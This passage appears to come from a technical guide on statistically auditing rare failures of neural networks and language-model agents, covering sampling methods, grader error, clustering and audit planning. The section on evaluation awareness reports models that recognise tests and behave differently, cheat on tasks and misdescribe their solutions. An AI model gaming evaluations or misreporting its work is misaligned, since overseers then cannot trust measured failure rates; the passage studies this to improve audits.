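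*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted splitting to neural networks and is the source of the older method in that comparison. The method removes the worst 90% of particles at each level and replaces them all at once, which suits a graphics processor but is less precise. For a rate of one in a million and perfect chains, its relative error is √(54/N), so it needs about four times as many particles as the newer method to give an interval of the same width.

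Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had established that 172 of its 500 properties could fail. With 10,000 particles and 1,000-step chains, splitting found failures for all 172. Direct sampling with ten billion samples missed eight of them. Both methods correctly estimated a failure rate of zero for the other 328 properties.

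Splitting saved time over direct sampling only for failure rates below roughly one in a million. A splitting run typically took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for 10 billion direct samples. At a rate of one in a million, however, 185 million direct samples would match the splitting run's theoretical precision, and at the measured speed they would take 3.3 seconds. At a rate of 1%, splitting used at least 10 million runs of the network for a precision that 55,000 direct samples would give.

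On this network, increasing the number of particles from 1,000 to 100,000 made no visible difference to accuracy. Neither did increasing the chain length from 100 steps to 1,000 when 90% of the particles were removed at each level. Chain length mattered more on larger inputs. For digits with 784 pixels, Webb and colleagues got acceptable accuracy with 250 steps and high accuracy with 1,000, while colour photos with 3,072 values needed even longer chains. On a photo classifier with about 2 million parameters, each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for 5 million direct samples. The published error bars show the spread over 30 runs and have no guaranteed coverage. If the chains are too short, all the runs can give similar but wrong estimates.

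### A guarantee for any number of particles

The 2021 method of Tit and colleagues turns splitting into a pass-or-fail test with a stated error probability. The auditor chooses a threshold p0 and a maximum number of replacements, m. The network passes if the lowest score is still not positive after m replacements. Because the number of replacements follows a Poisson distribution, the chance of wrongly passing a network at the threshold is

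P(a Poisson count with mean −N × ln p0 is at least m),

and the auditor picks the smallest m for which this is at most δ. The formula is exact for any N, whereas most results about splitting hold only as N becomes large. With two particles, a threshold of 10^-30 and δ = 0.01, m is 167. With 20 particles it is 1,470.

Using only two particles makes the test very quick but also very likely to reject good networks. A network needs a failure rate of about 10^-40, ten billion times lower than the threshold, to have a 90% chance of passing. With 20 particles, a rate of about 10^-33 is enough. Two particles are also too few to estimate a rate usefully, since for a rate of one in a million the 95% interval would extend about 170-fold in each direction.

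The guarantee still depends on running the chains for enough steps. Tit and colleagues prove that the true distribution approaches the ideal one exponentially fast as the number of steps, t, grows, but the proof doesn't establish how large t must be for a particular network. Their experiments used 20 to 40 steps. On ImageNet photos, with a threshold of 10^-15, the test used between about 1,000 and 1,500 runs per image and took 15 to 34 seconds. By the zero-failure rule, 1,500 direct runs without a failure would support a bound of 0.2% at 95% confidence. Supporting a bound about twelve orders of magnitude smaller depends on 20-step chains producing samples like those from much longer chains.

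The ACAS Xu results give some reason for doubt. Tit and colleagues ran 225 tests with a threshold of 10^-50, two particles and 40-step chains, and compared the results with those of the formal verifier ERAN. The results matched in 210 of the 219 cases that ERAN decided. In the other nine, splitting passed a network that ERAN rejected, in all ten repetitions. Tit and colleagues say the threshold was not low enough, which would mean that the true rates were below 10^-50. With five inputs, a failure region that small would typically span about 10^-10 of the input range in each direction, which is finer than ordinary 32-bit numbers can represent. Unless ERAN was wrong, it seems more likely that the chains never reached the failures.

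### Using the gradient

The 2023 method of Tit and colleagues shortens the chains by using the neural network's gradient to move towards higher scores instead of at random. The gradient is a measure of how the score responds to a small change in each input, and calculating it takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

Gradient methods need a smooth target, so sharp levels don't suit them. Let V be the amount by which an input's score falls short of zero, with V = 0 for a failing input. The program gives each input a weight of e^(−βV) and raises β in stages from zero, where every input counts equally, to infinity, where only failures count. The estimate is the product of the average changes in weight:

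p ≈ product over all stages of the average of e^(−(next β − current β) × V).

On the digit with a failure rate near 10^-16, this method needed chains of about 10 steps where the older one needed 500, and its results varied much less between runs. On an artificial problem with a known failure rate, its advantage over methods without gradients disappeared at a rate of 10^-6 once all the methods had enough runs, but remained at 10^-12.

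For the real networks, no independent measurement was possible, so the reference values came from very long runs of the gradient method itself. As their chains got longer, the other methods' estimates moved towards the same values. This is reassuring, but all the methods could still have missed the same region. Unlike the 2021 test, the 2023 method doesn't give an exact error probability. Its theory shows that the estimate is right on average and approaches the true rate as the number of particles grows.

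An estimate that is correct on average can still be far off in most runs. Suppose a network has two failure regions, A and B, where B accounts for 90% of the failure rate, and at some early level only one input in 10,000 is on a route to B. With 1,000 particles, about nine runs in ten contain no such input, and their estimates are about ten times too low. In the other runs, the estimate is about ten times too high. The average is correct, but most auditors do only one run, and most of them would get the low estimate.

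### When a failure region goes unseen

Importance sampling can go wrong in the same way. In the earlier example, the network failed whenever a normally distributed input exceeded 4.753, and the auditor drew inputs from a distribution centred on that value. Suppose the network also fails when the input is below −3.8. The true failure rate is now 73 in a million, but the auditor still estimates about one in a million, with the same interval of ±23%. Each draw from the auditor's distribution has less than a one in 10^17 chance of landing in the second region, so no realistic increase in sample size would reveal it. Direct sampling would have a 95% chance of finding a failure within about 41,000 runs.

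Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this result in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. If Q covers only one of two such regions, the estimate settles on the rate for that region, and the true relative error can grow exponentially as failures become rarer. The usual diagnostic, the spread of the weighted results, can still look normal.

Arief and colleagues also demonstrated this in a two-dimensional problem with two failure regions. They ran the cross-entropy method, a standard procedure that starts with a less rare event and adjusts Q in stages. It covered only one region and gave about half the true rate, yet the reported relative error was below 1% in some of the tests. They warn that splitting carries a similar risk, because it relies on the particles moving freely enough to find every region.

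Repeating the estimate from different starting points can reveal missed failure regions if each region has a fair chance of receiving some particles. If an adversarial attack finds a failure where the sampler never went, the estimate is incomplete. Neither check can rule out further missed regions, so the auditor can also reserve part of the sample budget for direct sampling. If 3 million direct samples contain no failures, the failure rate is below one in a million at 95% confidence, wherever the failures are. A splitting estimate of 10^-9 for the same network may be right, but direct sampling supports only the bound of one in a million.

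### Settling for a bound

Arief and colleagues respond to the problem by bounding the failure rate instead of giving a point estimate. Their method, Deep-PrAE, calculates an upper bound, and a similar procedure gives a lower bound. It assumes what they call orthogonal monotonicity: if an input causes a failure, so does any input that is at least as extreme in every variable. A single safe run then shows that every input no more extreme in any variable is also safe.

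The method has two stages. The program first draws inputs widely across the whole space, runs the system on them and rules out everything that the safe runs prove safe. The remaining region must contain every failure. Its boundary is very jagged, so the program trains a small neural network to describe a simpler region that still contains all of it. The program then finds the most likely points of this simpler region and uses importance sampling, with one component of Q for each point, to measure the region's probability. Since Q is built for a region whose shape is known, no part of it goes missing. If ε is the allowed relative error, the guarantee is

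P(estimate < (1 − ε) × p) < δ,

which is the direction that matters for safety. The number of runs grows only with a power of ln(1/p).

In the two-dimensional problem, where rates were as low as 4 × 10^-24, the bounds contained the true rate in every test with 30,000 samples. Skipping the neural network and using the jagged region directly gave upper bounds about 100 times higher.

Arief and colleagues also simulated a self-driving car following another vehicle for 60 seconds, with 15 random actions by the driver in front. They estimate that checking whether the crash rate was below 10^-8 in one setting takes 1,000 simulations and about 400 seconds with their method, versus 3.7 months with direct sampling. The relative error of about 1% applies to their upper bound on the crash rate, and the rate itself could be much lower.

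The assumption is plausible for a car that follows another, since harder braking in front is usually more dangerous. It is much less plausible for an image classifier, which can fail on a small patch of inputs and work correctly beyond it. If such patches exist, the guarantee no longer holds. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) also objects that a method that gives only upper bounds under certain conditions may be of little practical use. The paper's own version of importance sampling, also built with a neural network, needed 43 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

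Bernard and colleagues instead assume a known limit on how fast the score can change, and derive bounds from it. One run at the centre of a box is then enough to label the whole box if the score there is far enough from zero. The bounds are certain if the limit is correct and the probability of each box can be calculated. As the number of runs grows, the gap between the bounds shrinks at least as fast as in the rule for boxes proved safe. Bernard and colleagues prove that no deterministic method that only observes scores can guarantee a faster rate.

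### Rare outputs of language models

Both methods are harder to apply to language models, because there is no obvious way to score how close a prompt is to causing a failure. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is little research on estimating such small probabilities, and discusses two predecessors.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024) used importance sampling to estimate how often a model produces a particular token (a word or part of a word) when prompts come from a fixed distribution. They tested small models on tokens just common enough that they could measure the true rates with very large direct samples. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both were more accurate than direct sampling with the same number of runs. The results are point estimates. An auditor could add an interval based on the spread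 of the importance weights, but it wouldn't account for any kind of prompt missing from Q, the distribution used for importance sampling. According to Wang and colleagues, the method also needs a newly tuned Q for every behaviour.

Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) studied how a risk grows from a small test to a deployment with many more queries. For each test query, they estimated the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, predicts how the highest of these probabilities should rise as the number of queries grows. The researchers fitted this relationship to the test queries, extrapolated it, and compared the forecasts with results from up to a thousand times as many queries.

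Such a forecast has no guaranteed confidence level, because it assumes that the pattern continues beyond the data. If the model usually fails on a type of query that occurs once in 10 million, and a test of 10,000 queries includes none of that type, the fitted curve doesn't account for those failures. An auditor can calculate the statistical uncertainty of the fit, but that doesn't include the risk that the pattern fails to hold beyond the data.

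SCARCE, from June 2026, is a form of splitting that learns its score from examples. An encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, and the program compares new inputs with examples labelled as failures or safe. The closer an input is to the failures, the higher its score, so an expert doesn't have to define what counts as close to failing. The program sets the intermediate levels so that about 10% of particles survive each one.

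Its guarantee resembles the one behind CountingProVe. If the estimate at each level is not too high on average, then

P(estimate ≥ true rate / δ) ≤ δ,

however early the auditor stops. At 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true rate. An estimate of one in 100,000 thus implies that the true rate is at least one in 2 million, and places no limit on how much higher it could be. Wang and colleagues at one point call the estimate a valid upper bound on the failure rate, but the inequality gives only a lower one. It protects against exaggerating a danger, whereas a safety audit mainly needs protection against understating it. They acknowledge that the bound is loose, and that its condition at the intermediate levels has no general guarantee for a finite number of particles.

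SCARCE's measured accuracy is much better than the guarantee. On 100 handwritten digits with random changes, its average estimates were within 0.3% of the average from a million direct samples per digit, while a conventional splitting method gave more than twice the correct figure. However, these tests were fairly easy because the average failure rate was 0.4%, which about 95,000 direct samples can measure to within 10%.

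The language-model test concerned jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its safety rules. Wang and colleagues estimated the probability of a violation per turn in a population where a share η of users attempt a jailbreak. A second model judged whether a violation had occurred. The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, across five turns and several values of η down to 0.001. But the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the test can't show that the estimates are accurate to within 2.6%.

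The rarity in this test was also partly artificial. Between 5% and 25% of the attempts succeeded, and multiplying by η = 0.001 gave a rate between one in 20,000 and one in 4,000. The auditor chooses η, so the only unknown is the success rate among attackers, which is easy to sample directly. The results therefore provide little evidence about failures that are rare even among attackers.

SCARCE also needed a correction for the difference between a high score and a violation. The correction is the share of high-scoring cases that are violations, divided by the share of violations that score highly. When Wang and colleagues applied the method to a different style of attack, the old correction gave an error of about 42%, and refitting the correction reduced the error to 2.9%. Refitting requires labelled violations from the new setting, which are hardest to collect when violations are rare.

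## When the stated confidence is wrong

A larger sample would not have reduced SCARCE's 42% error on a new style of attack. A confidence level accounts only for how far a random sample may differ from the distribution it came from. It depends on the assumptions that this is the right distribution, that the samples are independent, that someone judges each output correctly and that the auditor chose a method before seeing any results. If one of these assumptions is false, the interval can miss the true failure rate far more often than δ allows, and drawing more samples in the same way doesn't help.

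### Testing on the wrong inputs

ACAS Xu network 4.9 fails property φ2 on 0.15% of inputs drawn uniformly from the input box. Suppose all of these failures lie in a zone with 5% of the box's volume, so that 3% of the inputs in the zone fail. If encounters are spread evenly within the zone, the failure rate in service is 3% of the share of encounters that fall there.

| Share of encounters in the zone | Failure rate in service | Compared with the uniform rate |
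|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.015% | a tenth |
| 5% | 0.15% | the same |
| 40% | 1.2% | eight times |

The error can therefore have either sign. To bound it, the auditor needs the largest ratio W between an input's probability in service and its probability in the test. Then

failure rate in service ≤ W × failure rate in the test.

In the last row, W is 40/5, or 8. If 100,000 test runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound is 0.003% for the test distribution and 0.024% for service. Lowering the service bound to 0.003% takes either 800,000 runs from the test distribution or 100,000 new runs drawn in the proportions found in service. For a small network the new runs take about a second, so the hard part is finding the proportions. If flight records show only that the zone's share is between 10% and 40%, the auditor should report a failure rate of 0.3% to 1.2% and base the verdict on the higher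 figure.

Without some limit on W, the test cannot bound the failure rate in service. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that all the failures could lie among inputs that the test almost never samples and that users send constantly. A limit on the overall difference between the two distributions is of limited use. Even if no set of inputs differs in probability by more than 0.1 percentage points, the failure rate could be 0.1 percentage points higher in service, which is over 30 times the bound of 0.003%.

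Language-model tests often differ visibly from ordinary use. Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. If a model handles all 520 AdvBench prompts safely, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, but that bound applies only to prompts of that kind. Kaur adds that the comparison doesn't show how far the collections are from real attacks, since there seems to be no large public record of attack traffic.

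### When a model suspects a test

An ACAS Xu network gives the same output for the same five inputs in a simulator and in the air. A language model may act differently if it detects signs of a test, so even realistic prompts can give the wrong failure rate.

Models now commonly suspect that they are being tested, and often don't mention it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Auditors therefore can't correct for this just by excluding the cases where a model mentions a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in the institute's pre-release tests.

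The effect on the failure rate is harder to predict. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in a safety test and in roughly comparable real use, and all six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the test checked whether the models respected warnings and that the gaps were between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, so the failure rates measured in the test were too high. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

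Suspicion alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model that it was being evaluated, its performance didn't change significantly. Telling it what the test measured improved its results a lot if the stated objective was correct and worsened them a lot if it was false. In the original test, according to Infobae, 61.3% of attempts succeeded when the model had guessed the right objective, compared with 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

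A small experiment on another company's model found the opposite effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment used only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But if a rarer failure showed the same fivefold difference, an upper bound of 0.1% from a test the model could recognise would correspond to about 0.5% in deployment.

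Knowing how often a model suspects a test is not enough to correct the estimated failure rate. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that test awareness had shaped a choice. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. An auditor can measure it by running the same tasks with and without clues that they are tests, or with different stated objectives, and reporting the spread in failure rates next to the confidence interval.

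The other remedy is evidence from real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes monitoring live traffic and having models continue real conversations from which the company has removed identifying details. But monitors can miss failures, and rare failures may take a long time to appear. In replayed conversations, another model has to simulate the tools, and an inconsistent answer from a simulated tool can reveal to the model that it is being tested. OpenAI also found that models that did better in the test tended to do better in production, so a test may rank models usefully even when its failure rates are wrong.

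### Many answers to the same prompt

Auditors often collect several answers to each prompt. These answers tend to succeed or fail together, so a repeat usually adds less information than a new prompt. The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures how much less. It is 0 if all prompts have the same failure rate, and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does. For n answers in total, with m for each prompt, the effective sample size is

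n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 prompts, 100 answers each and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 20.8, so the 100,000 answers give as much information as about 4,800 independent ones. The estimated rate is still correct on average, but an interval calculated as if all 100,000 answers were independent would be 4.6 times too narrow. If failures are common enough for the normal formula to work, a 95% interval calculated this way would contain the true rate only about a third of the time. Collecting more answers to the same prompts hardly helps, because n_eff cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by ρ, which is 5,000 here.

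Correlations can be much higher than 0.2. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured values between 0.59 and 0.95 on a code benchmark. At 0.59, even unlimited repeats of a task give less information than 1.7 independent answers.

If new prompts are free, the best plan is one answer for each. If producing a prompt costs as much as g answers, the most informative number of answers per prompt for a given budget is

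m = √(g × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

For g = 25 and ρ = 0.2 this gives 10. The table shows what a budget worth 35,000 answers buys.

| Answers per prompt | Prompts | Total answers | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,346 | 1,346 | 1,346 |
| 5 | 1,167 | 5,833 | 3,241 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 3,571 |
| 20 | 778 | 15,556 | 3,241 |
| 100 | 280 | 28,000 | 1,346 |

The optimum is fairly flat, so a rough estimate of ρ from a pilot run is good enough, but getting the number badly wrong wastes more than half the budget.

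When there are plenty of failures, the auditor can avoid ρ by calculating the failure share for each prompt and treating these shares as the sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) derives standard errors for such clustered data. This method no longer works when there are few or no failures. Kaur warns against putting n_eff into the exact interval, which needs a whole number of independent runs, and recommends a model of the clustering such as the beta-binomial, in which each prompt has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution.

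The choice makes a big difference to a clean sample. These are the 95% upper bounds if none of the 100,000 answers fails:

| Assumption | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| All answers independent | 0.003% |
| Beta-binomial with ρ = 0.2 | 0.022% |
| Any pattern of failures with ρ = 0.2 | 0.06% |
| No assumption about repeats | 0.30% |

A sample with no failures contains no information about ρ, so the value has to come from earlier tests. Without that value, only the last row, which applies the zero-failure rule to 1,000 prompts, is safe.

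Prompts can be clustered too. If an auditor writes 25 prompts from each template and results from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, the same formula gives an effective sample size of less than a third of the number of prompts. The auditor should then treat each template as the unit of analysis.

Published results don't always make the unit clear. Kaur discusses Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model, in which four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But the test drew five responses to each prompt, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so a reader can't calculate the rate per response, the rate that matters to users.

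### Graders that make mistakes

Checking φ2 is trivial, but judging a language model's answer usually takes a person or another model, and both make mistakes. Let s be the share of real failures that the grader flags (its sensitivity) and f the share of safe outputs that it flags by mistake (its false-alarm rate). If p is the true failure rate, the expected share of flagged outputs is

q = s × p + f × (1 − p).

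If the true failure rate p is 0.01%, the false-alarm rate f is 0.1% and the grader misses no failures, 100,000 outputs will contain about 10 failures and 100 false alarms. The raw rate is then 0.11%, eleven times the true rate. Missed failures make the raw rate too low. If the grader misses 20% of failures and raises no false alarms, the raw upper bound is 80% of what it should be, and a zero-failure test for a threshold of 0.001 at 95% confidence needs 3,744 runs instead of 2,995.

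Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders. The auditor has to estimate s and f from outputs that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes it. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the margin is

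z × √[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m0 + p² × s(1 − s)/m1] / (s − f),

where people have labelled m0 safe outputs and m1 failures.

Dividing by s − f widens the interval even if the auditor knows both error rates exactly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance grows with the inverse square of this difference, and that epidemiologists have long warned against applying the correction indiscriminately. With a grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of safe outputs, the auditor needs about 2.8 times as many samples as the flagged share alone would suggest.

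Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with error rates of 10% and 30%, using 1,000 graded outputs and 200 human labels. Uncorrected 95% intervals almost never covered the true rate, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected intervals covered it close to 95% of the time throughout. On real comparisons between chatbots, coverage was 95% to 99%, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

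The correction is much less helpful when failures are rare. For example, with 100,000 outputs, p = 0.01%, s = 80%, f = 0.1%, and labels for 10,000 safe outputs and 100 failures, the margin is ±0.08 percentage points, eight times the failure rate. Nearly all of that margin comes from uncertainty about f, so even with unlimited graded outputs, narrowing it to ±0.005 points would take about 2.4 million human-labelled safe outputs.

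Having people check every flagged output takes far less work. In this example there are about 108, of which about eight are real failures. Checking them removes the false alarms but not the misses, which the auditor can measure by giving the grader a set of known failures. Suppose the grader catches 80 out of 100. With half of δ for each source of error, the upper bound on the rate of confirmed failures is 0.0158% and the lower bound on sensitivity is 71%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0158% / 0.71, or about 0.022%. Ignoring the misses would have given 0.014%.

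Testing checkers on known failures works only if those failures are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The checkers also need time for each case. peralice skimmed the flagged attempts by Fable 5.2 and thought they were false alarms, but found on closer inspection that the model had misdescribed its solutions. AISI tested its cheating monitor on hand-picked examples and reports the measured cheating rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases. This is correct as long as false alarms are rare.

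If failures are common, an auditor can account for clustering and grader error together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of review items were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity (1 − f) was 0.968. The researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times, drew new error rates for the grader each time, applied the correction and took the middle 95% of the results. This procedure is useless when no failures are flagged, because every resample will also have none.

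All of this assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in the labelled set as in the audit. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid when the share of failures differs between the two, while several alternatives become biased. But if one model writes longer or more evasive answers than another, those error rates may well change, and people then need to label a new set.

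### Settings chosen after the results

People rarely rerun an audit because the network looked too safe, so choosing when to rerun or stop based on the results nearly always makes the upper bound too low. Confidence sequences solve the problem of stopping when the interval looks good, but other errors of this kind need different remedies.

If an auditor runs a 95% test with five random seeds and reports only the best result, the chance of passing a network whose failure rate is exactly at the threshold rises from 5% to 23%. Every run is valid evidence, so the auditor should pool them. Five zero-failure tests for a threshold of 0.001 total 14,975 runs, and in a fixed plan of that size a network can have up to eight failures and still pass. If the auditor kept trying seeds until one passed, the number of runs depended on the results, so the auditor needs to use a confidence sequence for the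 pooled data.

The auditor can prevent seed-picking by committing in advance to a seed that nobody controls, such as the numbers of a future public lottery. A reviewer can ask for the log of all runs, or repeat the test with a new seed, in which case a network at the threshold would produce at least one failure 95% of the time.

With a threshold of 1% and a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, a "yes" from PROVERO supports a failure rate of at most 1.1%. If the auditor gets a "no" and tries again with a tolerance of one point, a "yes" supports only a rate of at most 2%, and the two attempts together have up to twice the stated error probability. The audit plan should state the highest failure rate that could pass, so that a change of tolerance is visible. A reviewer can also rerun the tool at nearby settings to see whether the verdict changes. Bounds that hold with certainty can be computed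 repeatedly without this added risk of error, and the tightest of them is still valid.

**The best of several methods.** If five methods each give a valid 95% upper bound, the lowest of the five may be wrong up to 25% of the time. Dividing δ by five makes the lowest bound valid again, but a zero-failure test then needs about 1.5 times as many runs. The auditor can instead compare the methods on a pilot sample and use only the best one on fresh data. Picking the narrower of the exact interval and Hoeffding's is harmless, because the exact one is always narrower. Picking the lowest of several splitting estimates is much worse, because it tends to select runs that missed a failure region. A reviewer can ask for the results of every method the auditor tried.

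The same applies to a model's temperature (how random its answers are), the choice of grader and the scoring rule. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates the effects of these choices from random variation between prompts and repeats. Only the random variation averages out as the sample grows. If there is no clear reason to prefer one setting, the auditor should run several and report the range next to the main estimate.

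Kaur recommends that developers publish the types of harm, the target rates, the sampling plan and the decision rule before deciding whether to deploy. A reviewer can then compare the final report with the plan. Developers often publish too little for this comparison at present. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials, and none that gave the information on clustering needed to interpret it.

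## Two worked audits and a guide to choosing a method

An audit plan is easiest to write in the order in which its parts depend on each other:

1. Define the property and the input distribution.
2. Derive the threshold from the harm that people will tolerate, in the same unit as the sample.
3. Count the verdicts that must all be right together, and divide δ among them.
4. Choose a provisional acceptance number.
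5. Run a small pilot to measure speed, cost and, if possible, the rough failure rate.
6. Choose the method.
7. Write down the final settings, including the stopping rule and what will happen after a failure.
8. Run the audit.
9. Report the result, whatever it is.

The acceptance number is provisional until the pilot because it depends on the network's likely failure rate. If failures are rare, the pilot gives little information about that rate, but it still measures computing time and tests the grader. Pilot runs don't count towards the audit because the auditor saw their results before fixing the plan.

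In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also asks evaluators to specify the purpose of an evaluation before they develop or run a test. If they change the protocol between runs, the guide recommends recording each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

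### When the budget is too small

An auditor who needs only a verdict should first give up measuring the rate precisely, and then lower the acceptance number, the number of failures allowed in the test. For a threshold of 0.0001 at 95% confidence, allowing no failures instead of one cuts the sample from about 47,400 runs to 29,956. The public is as well protected as before, but the developer is worse off, because a system with a tenth of the permitted failure rate now passes 74% of the time instead of 92%.

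The auditor can raise the threshold next. Tripling it cuts the number of runs to a third. Because the threshold depends on how many inputs the system will face in service, the auditor can keep the expected harm the same by approving the system for only a third of the planned use until it passes a stricter test.

The confidence level should be the last thing to lower, because lowering it saves so little. Going from 95% to 90% cuts the number of runs needed by 23% but doubles the chance of wrongly passing a system at the threshold. Even that saving is partly an illusion, because 23,025 runs without a failure support an upper bound of 0.01% at 90% confidence and 0.013% at 95%. Both bounds come from the same evidence, so using the lower confidence level only hides a 30% rise in the bound.

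### Audit one: 45 small controllers

Suppose an auditor has 45 controllers the size of the ACAS Xu networks, with one property for each and inputs drawn uniformly from a box. The threshold is 0.001, and the auditor wants 99% confidence that every pass is correct. Each test gets δ = 0.01/45, or about 0.00022, and the zero-failure rule requires

n ≥ ln(4,500) / (−ln 0.999) ≈ 8,408 clean runs.

The slowest speed that Marzari and colleagues measured for ACAS Xu was 0.6 seconds per million runs. At that speed, 8,408 runs take five milliseconds, and all 45 tests take about a quarter of a second.

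With runs this cheap, the smallest valid sample is a poor choice. A controller with a failure rate of 0.0001 would get through 8,408 runs without a failure only 43% of the time, so if all 45 were that good, the auditor would still reject about 26 of them. A million runs for each controller take 27 seconds in total. The auditor can use them in two ways:

- With an acceptance number of zero, a million clean runs support a threshold of about 0.0000084, some 120 times stricter than the original one.
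- If the threshold stays at 0.001, the acceptance number can rise to about 890. A controller with a failure rate of 0.0008, only a fifth better than required, then passes 99.9% of the time.

The second plan is usually better, since the threshold is based on the harm and fast computing is no reason to make it stricter. The auditor can still report the exact upper bound for each controller. Doing so adds no risk of error, because a controller passes exactly when its upper bound is at or below the threshold.

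If more than 890 runs fail, the controller does not pass, but its failure rate may still be below the 0.001 threshold. To show that the rate is above the threshold, the auditor needs more than about 1,110 failures, if those verdicts must also have 99% joint confidence. Counts between these two numbers are inconclusive, but real ACAS Xu networks would rarely produce them. Marzari and colleagues sampled 33 of these networks a million times each for φ2. One had no failures, and the other 32 failed on between 0.15% and 2.8% of inputs, or at least 1,500 failures each.

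**After a failed test.** A second sample from the same controller is rarely useful, and picking the better of the two results is invalid. The auditor should first rerun the failing inputs, which takes microseconds, to check that the program judging the outputs is correct. What happens next depends on why the controller fails:

- If the behaviour is dangerous, the developer can retrain the controller. The new version needs fresh inputs and its own share of δ. If the plan gives the first submission half of δ, the second a quarter and so on, the joint confidence holds for any number of submissions. Under the zero-failure rule, each new submission then takes only 693 more runs than the last.
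- If the failures lie in one corner of the input region, the operator can hand over to another controller there. The auditor then tests the remaining region on new inputs.
- If the behaviour is acceptable, as the ACAS Xu researchers said of φ2, the property was badly chosen. The auditor can correct it and start again, but has to report the first result too.

**Certain bounds.** Running branch and bound for an hour on each controller would take 45 hours in series, which is usually a waste of time if you only need a pass or fail verdict. At this threshold, the bounds that Boetius and colleagues calculated were enough to fail networks 4.3 and 5.8 after ten seconds, but network 4.9 was still undecided after an hour. Direct sampling decides network 4.9 in under a second. If a controller has no failures in a million runs, the natural next step is an ordinary verifier.

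The hour is worthwhile when the auditor needs boxes that are proven safe, either as an operating limit or because the input distribution will change. Boetius and colleagues show that the exact box probabilities this requires can be computed for many distributions, including mixtures and Bayesian networks (models in which some inputs depend on others). Correlated normal inputs also work if the auditor adds a layer before the network to turn independent inputs into correlated ones.

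Bounds that hold with certainty are also practical for narrower questions. On ACAS Xu network 1.1, Boetius and colleagues let only two of the five inputs vary, each by at most 5% of its range, and bounded the probability of each advisory. Their 125 problems took 21 seconds each on average and 209 seconds at most. With so few inputs varying, an auditor could run this check around every important operating point.

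### Audit two: a language-model agent

Now suppose a company wants to deploy an agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools, and will accept a forbidden action in at most one run in 10,000. Each test run uses a new task drawn at random from the expected workload and a fresh copy of the agent's working environment, so the runs are independent. Assume each run costs $0.05 and takes 30 seconds, including grading.

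| Plan with zero allowed failures | Runs | Cost | Time in series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.0001, 90% confidence | 23,025 | $1,151 | 192 hours |
| Threshold 0.0001, 95% confidence | 29,956 | $1,498 | 250 hours |
| Threshold 0.0001, 99.9% confidence | 69,075 | $3,454 | 576 hours |
| Threshold 0.0003, 95% confidence | 9,985 | $499 | 83 hours |
| Threshold 0.001, 95% confidence | 2,995 | $150 | 25 hours |

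Running fifty copies of the agent in parallel would finish the 95% plan in five hours at the same cost. If the grader misses a fifth of the failures, the plan would need about 37,400 runs, which would cost $1,870.

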